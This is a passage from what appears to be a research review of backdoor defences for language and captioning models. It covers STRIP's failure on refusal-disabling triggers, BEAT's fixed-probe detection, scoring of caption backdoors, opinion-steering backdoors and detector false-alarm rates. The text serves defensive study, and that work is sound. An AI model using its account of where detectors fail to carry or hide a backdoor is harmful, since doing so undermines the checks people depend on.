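STRIP relies on the trigger forcing the same answer whatever else the input contains. To test this approach on backdoors that switch off refusals, Yi and colleagues added an unrelated question about flying a kite to each prompt and measured how much the model's first word changed. The results for triggered and clean prompts overlapped heavily, because a model that has stopped refusing still answers whatever request it receives. BEAT avoids the problem by using the same probe every time, so the normal answer is known in advance.

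Scoring a defence is harder too. Yang, Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the caption contains the attacker's phrase, so a defence that removed the phrase but left a wrong description would have an attack success rate of 0%. They measure caption quality only on clean pictures, so their results don't show how good the captions for triggered pictures are after the defence. If an attack steers the model's opinions, a single answer may not reveal whether it worked, because a clean model also sometimes writes negatively about a company. Researchers can only compare how often clean and backdoored models do so.

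False alarms are as much of a problem for language models as for image classifiers. When Yi and colleagues set BEAT's threshold using clean prompts, it caught 99% to 100% of triggered prompts but also flagged 5% to 8% of clean ones, which would be at least 50,000 in a million.
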